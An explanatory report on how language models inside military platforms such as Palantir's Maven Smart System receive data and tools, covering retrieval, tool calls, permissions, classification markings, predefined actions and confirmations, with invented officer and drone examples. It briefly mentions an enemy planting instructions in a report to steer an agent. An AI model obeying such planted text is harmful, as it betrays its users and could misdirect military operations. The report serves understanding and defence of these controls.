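# Data access and tool permissions for language models in military workflow platforms

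## How a language model in a military platform gets its data and tools

Armed forces usually use a large language model (a program, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, that produces text in response to text) inside a larger software platform that also holds their maps, reports and sensor feeds. Typically, one company (the developer) trains the model, and another (the integrator, such as Palantir or Scale AI) builds the platform and runs the model inside it. In the United States the customer is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since 2025.

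Settings in the surrounding software determine everything a model hosted in this way can read and every action it can set off, because a language model has only two sources of information. These are its training, which the developer finished before the military received the model, and whatever is in its input when it runs. The model cannot open a file or look up a radar track itself. Palantir's *Blocks*, a page of the public manual for the company's commercial product, warns customers that "an LLM only has access to what you specifically provide." James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The input is therefore probably the main way a commercial model can get classified material.

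### Retrieval and tool calling

The simpler way to fill the model's input is retrieval, in which the platform fetches stored data and places it beside the user's question before the model runs. In Palantir's commercial product, the person who builds an assistant picks the sources in advance. These may be documents or objects from the Ontology, Palantir's map of an organisation's data, which includes its vehicles, units and reports, the links between them, and the changes that users may make to them. For documents, according to Palantir's *Retrieval context*, the builder can pass the whole text to the model or have the platform search by meaning and pass on only the best-matching passages. If neither option is good enough, the builder can write a custom retrieval function.

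Suppose a logistics officer asks which trucks in a battalion will miss tomorrow's convoy. If the platform fetches last week's maintenance log instead of this morning's, the model will answer from the old log, and the answer may read just as well. An apparent reasoning error can therefore come from a gap in the data someone connected to the model. Palantir's *Ontology-augmented generation* advises first checking whether the platform retrieved the relevant text at all when an assistant fails on a question its documents should answer.

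Retrieval happens with each message, whether or not the model needs the material. Tool calling leaves more of the choice to the model. A tool is a function that the model can request and the platform can run, such as a database query or an edit to a record. For the officer's question, the sequence goes like this:

1. The builder has attached two tools to the assistant, a query over truck records and an action that books a repair slot. The platform puts a description of both into the model's input, along with the question.
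2. The model produces output. Instead of an answer, the output may be a request, which consists of a tool's name and the values to fill in, such as the battalion and the date.
3. The platform reads the request and runs it under the permissions of the invoking user, in this case the officer. If the officer may not see those records, the query does not return them.
4. The platform adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model then writes an answer or a further request.

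An agent is a model set up to repeat this loop several times to carry out a task. At every turn, the model produces only text. If it writes "I have booked the repair", the repair has been booked only if the platform ran the action. Palantir states in its manual that models have no direct access to tools and can only request them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also documents this loop for its Amplify software, in which a separate handler runs the requested tool, returns the result, and limits the model to data that the application's user can access.

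Palantir's *Tools* lists six current kinds of tool. An agent can query objects, submit an action that edits the Ontology, run a function, update a variable in the application around it, trigger a command in another Palantir application, or pause to ask the user for clarification. Functions and commands can extend an agent's reach further than a glance at its settings would show. A function may contain any amount of further logic, and the agent automatically uses the latest version unless the builder fixes one, so someone who edits the function can change what the agent does without editing the agent itself. Commands have effects outside the application the user is typing in. An auditor would therefore need to know what each tool does when it runs, as well as which tools the agent has.

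Builders can also set an action in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model. In AIP Logic, Palantir's no-code application for building such functions, they can insert a step that always submits a particular action with particular values.

### The Maven Smart System

Most public discussion of language models in military platforms concerns the Maven Smart System (MSS), the Pentagon's main AI-enabled platform for targeting and command. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws on unpublished Palantir documentation and open sources. MSS came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to troops. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employee protests. Palantir took its place shortly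 afterwards and now supplies the platform.

MSS gathers intelligence and operational data on a single map. A user can select a target that image-recognition software has marked, compare the available aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, the system drew on 179 data sources in 2024. CSIS takes that figure from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and industry sources told the think tank that the number has since grown a good deal. CSIS does not say how many of these sources a language model can query.

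Mazol put the number of people with access at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. On October 1, a new Marine Corps license opened the system to commands across that service, including the reserves. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, officials say that MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day, but they did not say which software reads them.

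Language models are a fairly recent addition to MSS. They enter it through AIP, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects models to the company's data platform. The documentation that CSIS reviewed describes three tools. Maven Threads lets users ask a model about documents they have uploaded, so they can add to the model's input without anyone granting a new data feed. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have their own information and tools. Maven Logic is for building, testing and releasing functions that run on language models, and it requires no programming. MSS also has a policy library, backed by a language model, for officers who handle the release of intelligence to allies.

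The military versions very probably work the same way as the commercial product described in Palantir's public manuals, though this is inferred from similarities between them. The commercial product also has an AIP Threads and an AIP Logic, according to Palantir's *AIP features*, and its AIP Chatbot Studio used to be called AIP Agent Studio. Palantir's *AIP Chatbot Studio* describes assistants "equipped with enterprise-specific information and tools", and the unpublished Maven documentation describes them in the same words. A Marine Corps licensing announcement (2025) also lists Foundry, Palantir's commercial data platform, as a component of MSS. Almost nothing has been published about how the military versions are configured, including which feeds, which tools and whose permissions apply in a given command.

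Separate copies of the platform run on networks of different classification. The new Marine license covers unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to a source cited in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). The earlier license covered only SIPRNet, the military's network for secret data. The Pentagon uses numbered "impact levels" for cloud systems. Level 6 takes data classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). Level 7, a label that Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official, refers to the tier above. A model that runs on one network is not automatically available on another, which is why Claude was for a long time the only choice in MSS. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to get its models onto classified networks, and Palantir announced in November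 2024 that it would offer them there through AIP.

### Six decisions that fix a model's reach

No single switch gives a model access to a military database. At least six separate decisions go into it, and different people take them.

| Decision | In Palantir's commercial product | In the military, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a model for a classified network | Not applicable | Defense Department officials |
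| Switching the model on in the platform | The customer's administrator; Palantir staff for restricted models | Not public |
| Granting a data feed | Technical staff who connect data to the Ontology | Not public for MSS as a whole |
| Attaching tools to an agent | Whoever builds the agent | Units may build on MSS; who may attach which tools is not public |
| Giving the user permissions | Administrators and owners of the data or project | Account process published; permissions inside the system not public |
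| Confirming an action | The user, if the builder has required it | Not public |

Officials clearly make the first decision. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to deploy their AI on Level 6 and Level 7 networks for what the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls "lawful operational use". An agreement does not mean that a model is ready to use. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense at the time that some of the companies were still settling details, and CSIS found it unclear which of the new models, if any, would appear in MSS. The armed services can also require their own approval. In the Marine Corps, according to a summary of the service's rules on Semper Admin, the Deputy Commandant for Information must approve any generative AI other than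 GenAI.mil, the department's general-purpose platform.

Once a model is on the network, somebody has to enable it. Palantir's *Enable AIP features* assigns this job to the customer's "enrollment administrator", the person in charge of one customer's installation, who accepts terms for each family of models and can restrict a family to particular organisations. Access to AIP as a whole can also be limited to chosen groups of users. Some families are marked "disallowed" for legal, geographical or infrastructure reasons, and only Palantir's support staff can make them available. When a customer has enabled an outside company that processes data for Palantir, Palantir may enable additional model families that qualify under the terms already accepted. Who acts as administrator for MSS is not public. The Marine Corps calls the system government-owned and contractor-operated, so the administrator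 could be a military officer or a Palantir employee.

Data feeds are the least clear of the six. Formal oversight of MSS moved in March 2026 to the Chief Digital and AI Office, the Pentagon's central office for data and AI, but neither the order for that move nor the CSIS account identifies who approves new feeds or who decides whether a language model may query them. Slightly more is known about the Marine Corps. Its *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026) offers units ready-made datasets on manpower, readiness, logistics and finance, each subject to governance rules in the manual. On any platform, personal and health information requires a privacy assessment and an approval for each specific use.

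The same announcement affects who can attach tools, because it lists MSS among the platforms on which Marine units may develop their own AI and software. Their products need no further cybersecurity steps as long as they stay within the platform's existing authorization to operate, the formal finding that a system is secure enough to run. Units should consult an AI working group beforehand, and the service reviews what they have built every quarter for compliance with its portfolio rules, which exist largely to prevent duplicate purchases. The announcement doesn't mention agents by name, but read literally, it would let a unit give an agent a new tool inside MSS without a new security review, provided the tool stays within the authorization. Adding a tool is an ordinary step in the commercial product. Palantir's *Getting started* describes how a builder chooses a model, writes its instructions,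 adds retrieval sources and tools, and presses "Publish".

User accounts are the best documented of the six. Under the 2025 announcement, a Marine needed a SIPRNet account, then registered with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which had helped develop MSS, and then requested access to the platform, which triggered a manual review. Anyone in one of the three large expeditionary forces who was refused or heard nothing within two business days was to contact a field service representative. The announcement does not make clear whether those representatives work for Palantir or the government, and it does not identify the reviewers. An account only lets its holder into the platform, and further permissions determine what the holder can see there. Those permissions matter more for a model's reach, because a tool call runs under the invoking user's permissions, so the same agent may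 return far more data for one officer than for another.

A builder in Palantir's commercial product can set an action to run automatically or only after the user confirms it. The builder makes this choice before the user sees the agent. The Pentagon has not published whether MSS restricts the automatic option for some or all kinds of action. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) criticized the department in July for how little it had told Congress and the public about its use of the models on classified networks.

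### Who should decide

Integrators say that the customer should choose the settings, that the platform should enforce them, and that a model should read no more than its user may read. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir's business in the UK and Europe, told Reuters in October 2026 that customers have full operational control of the software and decide whether any Palantir staff help to run it, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. He was responding to European worries about NATO's purchase of Maven, so this is a seller's assurance about a customer other than the Pentagon.

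The Pentagon holds that the law and the military's own chain of command should set the limits on how a model is used. It wants contracts that permit "any lawful use", with no further conditions from the company that trained the model.

Some developers want a say in how the military uses their models. Anthropic refused the "any lawful use" term over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge has since blocked that designation, as Prior (2026) reported in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban*. Conditions like Anthropic's depend on why someone is using a model, which is hard to tell from a platform's settings for feeds, object types and actions. An agent that queries vehicle locations looks much the same in those settings whether its user is planning a resupply or a strike.

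## The integrator's case that a model should read only what its user may read

Palantir's rule is that a model should read only what its user may read, and the rule does not address purpose. Palantir states this most strongly in *AIP Logic*, a page of its commercial manual: "The model can never see data the user is not authorized to read."

In a BBC interview during the war with Iran, republished by the news site MyJoyOnline, Palantir's Louis Mosley placed responsibility for how Maven is used on the company's customers. The BBC asked him about commanders under time pressure who might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. He called that a question for the military customers, who "decide the policy framework that determines who gets to make what decision", and added, "That's not our role." The Pentagon, citing operational security, would not tell the BBC who would be responsible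 if something went wrong.

Mosley was talking about decisions based on the system's output, not about data feeds. In October he assured Reuters that customers have full operational control of the software, which bears more directly on who sets a model's read access. Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, similarly told Janes (2026) in May that the system is "adaptable to the requirement of the military". Palantir's role is to build the controls. According to Fortune (2026), its chief executive, Alex Karp, has stressed the need for technical guardrails on technology that could be used for domestic surveillance, and an internal team of engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists builds privacy features into the products.

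Armed forces already decide who may see what, through clearances, release agreements with allies and access lists for sensitive programs. Giving a model only its user's permissions applies those decisions without a second set of rules for machines. The platform also enforces these limits outside the model. If a model misinterprets its instructions, or a sentence planted in a report leads it to request more data, the platform still runs the query as the user and returns only what the user may read. The same limits should hold when the model changes. After the Pentagon announced in February that it would phase out Claude, Palantir said that alternatives could replace it in Maven. Under this design, a replacement would start with the same access.

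In *AIP security and privacy*, Palantir also promises customers that outside companies hosting a model do not keep prompts or answers, train on them or let their staff see them. If that holds, a model can read a document without its developer learning what was in it.

The controls below come from the commercial manuals. They probably exist in MSS too, because unpublished documentation reviewed by CSIS describes MSS as "powered by the Palantir Platform".

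### Which models can run

The coarsest control is a switch that lets an administrator turn on a whole family of models. According to Palantir, the administrator does this by accepting terms that include those of the "subprocessors", the outside companies that provide the models.

A subprocessor may be a company other than the model's developer. Palantir's *Announcements* (2026) list Claude Haiku 5.5 as available to US government customers who have access to Claude through Google's Vertex AI cloud service, at impact levels 2 and 4, both below the classified tiers. The subprocessor there is presumably Google. The manual does not reproduce the terms, so it is unclear whether they always include the developer's own usage policy. None of the October 2026 announcements that give an impact level goes above 5, so they don't show which models run on the secret and top secret networks.

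Palantir used to require an administrator to accept terms for each model family separately. It may now add eligible families under terms already accepted, so a customer that wants only models it has tested must watch for new families. A new subprocessor still requires separate acceptance. Administrators can review the added families and turn them off, but turning off a family breaks every workflow that relies on one of its models.

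Administrators can also limit all of AIP to particular organisations within one installation. Palantir uses "organisation" to mean a strict boundary around a set of users and their data. If a project belongs to several organisations, AIP is enabled for its data only when it is enabled for all of them. If two commands share a project and one has refused AIP, neither can use it on that project's data.

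### What the query tool exposes

After an administrator enables a model, the person building the agent decides which data to offer it. For data in the Ontology, the builder does this mostly in the object query tool, by naming the object types the model may query. The builder can also list the properties, or fields, it may use from each type. For a vehicle type, a builder might include location and fuel but leave out the crew's names. The model can then filter and count the vehicles, inspect individual ones and follow their links to other objects. It cannot use the tool to query object types the builder has not named.

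Palantir recommends the list of properties as a way to save tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The list can also keep a field from the model, but it applies to every user of the agent, and the builder can change it. A field that only some users may see therefore needs protection outside the list.

Besides the query tool, a builder can give the model data by attaching a function that reads it or by placing documents and objects in the retrieval context. Palantir advises builders to make sure that all users of a chatbot have access to its retrieval context, because those who do not will run into errors. An officer who gets an error knows that something is wrong, but has less warning when a query runs over filtered records.

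### Filters on records and fields

Two users often have permission to open the same object type but should see different objects in it. Palantir has an older and a newer way to do this. Palantir's *Restricted views* describes the older one, a filter that compares the user's attributes with columns in the data and shows only the matching rows. In the manual's example, a company's sales representatives can see only the customers of their own branch.

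Palantir now recommends setting the filter on the object type itself in most cases, as its *Object and property security policies* explains. An object policy hides whole objects from a user. A property policy hides selected fields on objects the user can otherwise see and shows an empty value instead. Palantir's *Manage object security* adds that these policies can include markings and classifications, which makes it possible to protect a single table cell.

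A language model may misinterpret empty values and missing rows. A person who works with the system every day may know that a blank field can mean "not for you", but a model may report that nobody recorded a value unless its instructions explain the blank. Similarly, if an officer asks how many air-defence sites lie along a route, the agent will count only the sites she is allowed to see and may present that number as the total. She could then send a convoy the wrong way even though the permissions worked correctly.

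Palantir's manuals give two further warnings about such filters. The first is that a property policy cannot cover an object's primary key, its unique identifier. Anyone who may see a report can therefore see its identifier, and can learn who collected the report if the numbering reveals it. The second is that rules containing "not" can expose data. If a policy shows certain rows to anyone who is not a member of group X, a member of X may still get those rows, because some sessions carry only part of a user's permissions and can make a member look like a non-member.

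### Markings

Palantir's *Access control propagation* states that these filters apply only when data are read and do not follow the data afterwards. Protecting data wherever they go requires a mandatory control.

The simplest access control is a marking, a label such as "personal information" that an authorised person can attach to a file, a folder or a whole project. Palantir's *Markings* states that a user must hold every marking on the data to read it, and that no role makes up for a missing one. The owner of a dataset can share it freely but cannot remove its marking without a separate permission on the marking. A central office can therefore keep control of a category of data even when other people own the datasets.

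Everything inside a marked folder inherits the marking, and so does every dataset computed from marked data. Palantir's tutorial *Protecting sensitive data* follows airline passengers' birth dates from a raw table to the Ontology. If an administrator marked the raw table first, the marking would spread to everything derived from it and lock out every user not cleared for personal data. To avoid this, the engineer first drops the birth-date column from the last table. A colleague then approves a code change that stops the marking at that point, and the engineer rebuilds the data before marking the raw table.

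The software spreads the label automatically, but people decide where it may stop spreading. An intelligence officer who removes source details from a report before sharing it with an ally makes much the same decision. If the officer misses a detail, the platform will let the ally's users and their agents read it.

### Classification

Ordinary markings are a poor fit for military secrets. They have no ranks, so a clearance for top secret would not automatically include secret. They also require a reader to hold every marking on a document, so only someone with both markings could read a report marked for Britain and Canada, even though the purpose was to share it with either country.

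Palantir's *Classification-based Access Controls* describes a separate kind of mandatory control that deals with both problems. It sorts labels into categories, and each category has its own logic:

- In a hierarchy, a higher clearance includes the lower ones. A user cleared for top secret may read secret data.
- In an AND category, the user needs every label on the data. This suits compartments, which are access lists for particularly sensitive programs.
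- In an OR category, one matching label is enough. In the manual's example, a user who belongs only to the British group may read data labelled for release to Britain and Canada.

A user must satisfy every category at once. Someone of the right nationality still cannot read the data if their clearance is too low, or if their clearance is high enough but they lack access to the compartment.

Once an installation uses these controls, every project must have a classification, and whoever adds a raw dataset must classify the file. The platform then works out the classification of the data in the file by combining the file's label with the labels of all the data that went into it. Nobody can edit the result directly, and it is never less strict than any of its sources. A file and its contents can therefore have different labels. A user who satisfies only the file's label can see that the dataset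 exists, what it is called and how its columns are arranged, but none of its records. For some intelligence programs even that would reveal too much, so the file's label matters too.

A project can also have a classification ceiling. If someone raises the classification of a source in another project, the data derived from it may exceed that ceiling. That data stays protected at the higher level, but nobody can rebuild it, or anything in the project that depends on it, until someone resolves the conflict. Meanwhile, an agent reading from the project might be using old data.

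Palantir does not switch these controls on by default. Institutions use different labels, and customers need Palantir's help to configure them and the rules on which combinations are valid. In the part of the system that matters most to a military customer, then, the customer decides who has which clearance, but Palantir helps build the scheme that determines what each clearance permits.

### What administrators allow models to receive

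All of these controls set what a person may read, and the model inherits that person's access. Until October 2026, an administrator of the commercial product could not use markings to give models less access than their users had. A setting that Palantir announced on October 12 now lets an administrator create an allowlist of markings approved for language models.

AIP checks every marking that the user's current session can access, not just those on the data in the request, and blocks the request if any are missing from the list. Suppose the list contains markings A and B. A user who holds only A can still work with a model, but a user who also holds C cannot, even for a question about unmarked data, until she switches to a scoped session, which is a login with only some of her markings, that excludes C.

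This will mostly inconvenience the people with the widest access, such as senior analysts and staff officers, because they are the most likely to hold at least one unapproved marking. A new marking is also not on the allowlist at first, so everyone who receives it is shut out of AIP until an administrator approves the marking or they choose a narrower session. According to Palantir's *Configure scoped sessions*, scoped sessions are off by default, and an administrator has to define them beforehand. A customer that turns on the allowlist without preparing sessions could easily leave its best-informed users unable to use a model.

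The same allowlist covers every model family that Palantir provides, so a customer cannot let Gemini receive data with a given marking and withhold it from Claude. The exception is a registered model, which a customer connects itself, for example by running it on its own hardware in an air-gapped network. Palantir's *Bring your own model to AIP* explains that a registered model uses the general policy unless an administrator gives it a separate one, which then replaces the general policy completely. The separate policy can be stricter or looser. For example, an administrator can choose "Allow any data" for one registered model while the allowlist still applies to every other model. Whether the models in MSS count as provided or registered is not public.

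It is unclear from the announcement whether an administrator could use the list to keep all top secret data away from models. The announcement refers to "mandatory markings", a term that Palantir's page on classification uses for something separate from classification markings.

### The rule as an intersection

Taken together, the read controls amount to a simple rule, in which ∩ stands for the overlap between sets:

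what reaches the model = what the tool exposes ∩ what the invoking user may read ∩ what administrators allow models to receive

A record has to pass all three tests. The builder cannot widen a user's access, and even a user with every clearance cannot get records of an object type that the builder left out.

The October allowlist is stricter than an intersection because it blocks the whole request instead of removing the unapproved records. It should never let through more than the intersection would. A user must hold all of a record's markings to read it, so if every marking in her session is approved, every record she can read is approved too. If any marking is not approved, she gets nothing, not even the records that the intersection would have allowed. A scoped session that drops exactly the unapproved markings would recover those records, but she can choose only from sessions that an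 administrator has prepared. Filters with "not" in them could also interfere, since giving up a marking might make extra rows appear.

In this invented example, Major Ortiz is American, cleared for top secret, and belongs to a compartment called ELM. Captain Bell is British, cleared for secret, and belongs to ELM and a second compartment, OAK. Both use the same agent, whose only tool queries objects of type "report". The example assumes the platform filters each item by its stored labels.

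| Item | Level | Compartments (all needed) | Release to (one needed) | Ortiz's query returns it | Bell's query returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1, damaged bridge | Secret | None | USA, GBR, CAN | Yes | Yes |
| Report 2, fuel depot | Secret | None | USA, GBR | Yes | Yes |
| Report 3, airfield | Secret | None | USA | Yes | No |
| Report 4, radar site | Top secret | None | USA, GBR | Yes | No |
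| Report 5, port | Secret | ELM, OAK | USA, GBR | No | Yes |
| Intercept 6, radio traffic | Secret | None | USA, GBR | No | No |

Ortiz has the higher clearance but does not get Report 5, because she is not in OAK. Bell's country is on the release list for Report 4, but his clearance is too low for it. Both officers could open the intercept themselves, but neither gets it through the agent, because an intercept is a different object type that the builder did not include.

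If both ask the agent what threatens a convoy on the northern road, Ortiz's answer will draw on four reports and Bell's on three, with only two in common. The officers may well reach different conclusions. Unless someone has written a warning into the agent, neither will learn that the other's answer drew on different reports.

Suppose Ortiz also holds an ordinary marking for detainee interviews, which the administrators have not approved for models. Every request she sends to the agent then fails, even though none of the six items carries that marking. Bell, who never had the marking, is unaffected. If a scoped session leaves out the detainee marking but keeps Ortiz's classification labels, she can switch to it and get her four reports.

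An engineer then combines the five reports into one dataset. It becomes top secret because of Report 4 and requires both ELM and OAK because of Report 5. Report 3 restricts the dataset's release to the United States. Palantir's manual has no worked example of merging two lists of countries, but the result must be at least as strict as every source, and the United States is the only country on all five lists. Neither officer can open the new dataset. Ortiz lacks OAK, and Bell has neither the required clearance nor the required nationality. A dataset made from Reports 1 and 2 alone would be secret and releasable to the United States and Britain, so both officers could read it, but a Canadian entitled to read Report 1 could not.

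Object types are usually built on datasets like the combined one, and if "report" inherited that dataset's classification, the agent would return nothing to either officer. In a similar case in the manual, involving an airline's records of ordinary passengers and VIPs, the owner of the object type stops it from inheriting the dataset's markings and filters the rows individually. The same change would let the agent return reports, but Report 5 would be protected only if the labels and the filter were correct. Palantir provides a test window that shows what a given user would see under a new policy. Palantir says that making the change requires the owner role on the object type, but does not mention the separate permission normally needed to remove a marking.

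### Whether the user's permissions are the right limit

Palantir's own manual contains an exception to the claim that a model can never see what its user may not read. *Execution mode settings* describes two ways to run a function built in AIP Logic. By default, the function has the permissions of the person who runs it. In project-scoped mode, it has the permissions of the project that contains it. Users must still hold the markings on the data, so mandatory controls still apply, but a user could apparently get an answer from a dataset that nobody had shared with her. For such functions, "what the invoking user may read" in the formula becomes "what the project may read, if the user holds the markings".

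Project mode makes a function easier to supervise, which is a good reason for builders to choose it. By default, users can see only the logs of their own runs, and the platform keeps those for 24 hours. In project mode, everyone with access to the project can see the logs, and the builder can store a history of the last 10,000 runs. But project mode also weakens the link between what the model can read and what its user may read.

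Row filters may limit the damage. In *AIP Logic can't use Ontology types backed by Restricted Views*, a post on Palantir's community forum, a builder describes a function that used data from a restricted view and worked normally by default. The builder switched it to project mode so that colleagues could see the logs, and it failed because the platform could not create a suitable access token. If the platform always behaves this way, it blocks the function when it cannot apply the filter to a particular person, which is safer than running without the filter, but a single forum post is thin evidence that it always does.

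A larger objection is that, even when the rule works perfectly, permissions that were reasonable for an officer working alone may be too broad for one with an agent. Officers have permission to open far more than they ever read, and until now lack of time has protected much of that material. An agent can search everything the user may open and combine the results within minutes.

Palantir concedes part of this point in its guidance on markings. It warns that someone who is eligible to see a category of data should not always have access to it, and suggests using roles on individual projects to narrow access. For example, a finance employee trained to handle personal data should see only the personal data in financial records. The guidance also describes investigators who hold markings for several cases and must not let evidence from one leak into another. Scoped sessions exist largely to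 prevent such leaks. An investigator who logs in without one could run an agent over all of her cases at once, and the rule about users' permissions would allow it.

Palantir also makes a stronger promise, that its security controls give a model access "only to what is necessary to complete a task". But the controls cannot determine what a task requires. If a builder names three object types when the task needs only one, the model can access all three for every user whose permissions allow it. Whether the promise holds depends on how careful each builder is and whether anyone checks the tool list afterwards.

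The division of responsibility that Mosley described is also less clear in practice, because customers make most of the choices but only from settings that Palantir has designed. Before October 2026, no setting let an administrator block models from a marked category of data while still letting people read it. The administrator had to turn AIP off for a whole organisation, remove people's access to the data too, or trust every builder to leave the data out.

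## The integrator's case that a model should act only through predefined actions

An agent that reads the wrong records may mislead the officer who asked it a question. If it can also change records, the error reaches everyone who uses them, and the change may trigger events outside the platform. Palantir addresses this with action types, which are changes to the data that people define in advance. A model cannot make these changes itself and must ask the platform to make them.

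Integrators argue that predefined actions limit the harm a model can do if it makes a mistake or follows an instruction that an enemy planted in a report. An agent can use only the tools its builder attached, and the platform runs each of them. Each action type edits certain kinds of object, takes certain inputs and has its own conditions, and the platform can record who submitted each action. Palantir's *Why create an Ontology?* makes this case most fully. It promises "precise authorization grants" for every action by a person or an agent, and compares an agent to a new team member whose duties grow as colleagues come to trust it.

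How much protection this gives depends on what each listed tool can do. As with the read controls, the details come from the commercial manuals, and the military has not published how it configures actions in MSS.

### What each tool can change

The six kinds of tool in AIP Chatbot Studio differ a good deal in what they let a model change.

| Tool | What the model can change with it | Does a person confirm? |
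|---|---|---|
| Action | Objects and links in the Ontology, plus anything else the action type sets off | If the builder requires it |
| Object query | Nothing, since it only reads | No |
| Function | Depends on the function's code | Palantir lists no such setting |
| Update application variable | A value in the application around the agent, such as a filter | Palantir lists no such setting |
| Command | Whatever the command does in the user's open application | Yes, unless the builder turns this off |
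| Request clarification | Nothing, since it only puts a question to the user | Not applicable |

An action can do much more than edit a field. According to Palantir's *Explore other action types*, an action type can create or delete objects, change the links between them, run a function, send a request to an outside system, notify people or rebuild datasets. An agent with one action may therefore be able to do more than an agent with ten actions that each edit a single field.

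Palantir's *Core concepts* states that a function built in AIP Logic can edit the Ontology only when an action calls it, in which case the action's conditions apply. The action keeps using the function version its builder selected unless someone turns on automatic upgrades. A function attached directly to an agent upgrades by default, so a function inside an action is less likely to change after a reviewer approves it.

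Commands work on whatever the user has open. Palantir's *Use commands as tools in AIP Chatbot Studio* gives map examples in which an agent can move the view to a location, draw a polygon or remove temporary shapes. These changes are small, but an officer could lose a boundary they had sketched on the map.

Builders also choose how the model calls its tools. In "prompted" mode, the platform describes the tools in the model's instructions. This works with every model and every kind of tool but allows only one call at a time. "Native" mode uses the model's built-in ability to call tools. It is faster and allows several calls at once, but Palantir currently supports it only for some models and only for actions, object queries, functions and variable updates. An agent in native mode therefore can't use the tool for stopping to ask what the user meant.

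### What must hold before an action runs

Palantir's *Permissions* page for action types and the company's description of its agent tools together give five conditions for running an action that a model has requested:

1. The builder has attached the action type to the agent.
2. The invoking user can view the object types and link types that the action edits, as well as the datasources behind them. A reply in *Action submission*, a thread on Palantir's community forum, adds that the user must be able to see the action type itself and every resource it uses.
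3. The user holds any further edit permission. If an object type accepts edits only through actions, which is the default for new ones, the user needs none. If it also accepts edits by other routes, the user needs permission to edit the dataset that stores users' changes, or must pass the edit policy of the restricted view that supplies the data.
4. The submission criteria hold.
5. The builder has set the action to run automatically, or the user has confirmed it.

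When the builder requires confirmation, the agent fills in the action's form and the user can correct the values before submitting it, according to a forum reply to AryanThadani02, in *How does an Action Type Tool work in Palantir AIP?*

By default, anyone who can view an object of a new type can also edit it through an action if the submission criteria allow it. Palantir recommends this setting because permission to edit the underlying dataset would also let a user view everything in it, which is often more than the task requires. But the submission criteria are then the only thing that stops someone who can view a record from changing it. A user can also create objects that she cannot view, so an agent could file a report that its own user cannot open and check. Palantir also warns that the page for configuring an action does not show the permissions on the object types the action edits,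 so the builder has to look them up.

Each submission criterion compares two values. According to Palantir's *Submission criteria*, it can test the person submitting the action, for example by group or organisation, or one of the action's inputs. Builders can require all, any or none of a set of criteria to hold. In the manual's example, an airline lets only flight controllers change the aircraft assigned to a flight, and only to an aircraft that is still in operation.

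Each action type has its own criteria, even when several action types edit the same objects. If one action lets anybody reassign a vehicle and another lets only a few people do so, the restriction does not limit an agent that has both. A criterion about the user gives the same result whether the officer or her agent fills in the form. A builder who wants agents to have less power than people can create a separate action type with stricter criteria and give agents only that one.

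### An invented example with a surveillance drone

In this invented example, a brigade's intelligence staff use an agent with two tools. One queries drones and the areas they watch. The other is an action called "Reassign drone", which takes a drone and a new area as inputs. Its submission criteria require that the user belongs to the group "collection managers" and that the drone's status is "fit to fly". The builder has also required confirmation. Captain Reyes, a collection manager, asks the agent for better coverage of a river crossing, and it proposes moving a drone there. If the drone is not fit to fly, the submission criteria block the move; otherwise, the move waits for confirmation.

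Drone 7 belongs to a compartment that Reyes is not in, so the query tool would not return it. But she heard its number in a briefing and typed it into her question, so the model enters it in the form. The number is correct, but the platform refuses the action because Reyes may not view the drone.

Drone 4 has developed a fault. Reyes is allowed to view it, and it was fit to fly when the agent looked it up, but the ground crew changed its status a minute later. When Reyes submits the action, the platform checks the submission criteria against the drone's current status rather than the old data the model used, so it refuses the action and shows her the failure message that the builder wrote.

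Drone 2 is watching a road that a supply convoy will use in an hour. Moving it meets all the action's criteria because Reyes may view the drone, she belongs to the right group, and the drone is fit to fly. None of the criteria covers convoys. When the platform shows her the completed form, she remembers the convoy and rejects the move. If the builder had set the action to run automatically, the platform would have moved the drone.

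The builder could add a criterion that protects drones assigned to convoys, but somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and the Ontology has to hold the data that the rule needs. The platform is good at checking whether a person has authority and whether a stored value is right, but it can't check whether a permitted move is a good idea. It leaves that to the person who confirms the move, who may not be paying close attention.

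### When an action reaches another system

For an edit to the Ontology to turn a drone around, the drone's control software has to receive the new task. In the commercial product, an action can send the task through a webhook, a request to a program outside the platform. Palantir does not enable webhooks in actions by default, and configuring one takes extra permissions.

Palantir's *Webhooks* explains that the builder decides whether the platform sends the request before or after the edit. If the request goes first and fails, the platform leaves the Ontology unchanged and shows the user an error. If the request succeeds but the edit then fails, Drone 2 would fly to the river while the map still showed it over the road. If the edit goes first, the user may see a success message before the platform has sent the request, and the platform does not tell her if the request fails. The map would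 then show the drone over the river while it was still over the road. In either case of mismatch, an agent that later queried the Ontology would report the wrong position.

One confirmation can also change several systems at once. In Palantir's example of a fictional medical equipment manufacturer, an agent finds a way around a shortage of raw materials and an analyst reviews the plan. Carrying out the plan updates a warehouse system, three business-management systems and a production planner. The analyst who approves it may not know all five systems well.

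### When no user is present

Much of the appeal of agents is that they can work unattended. In Palantir's commercial product, a component called Automate can start an action or a function at set times or when a condition is met, such as the arrival of a new report.

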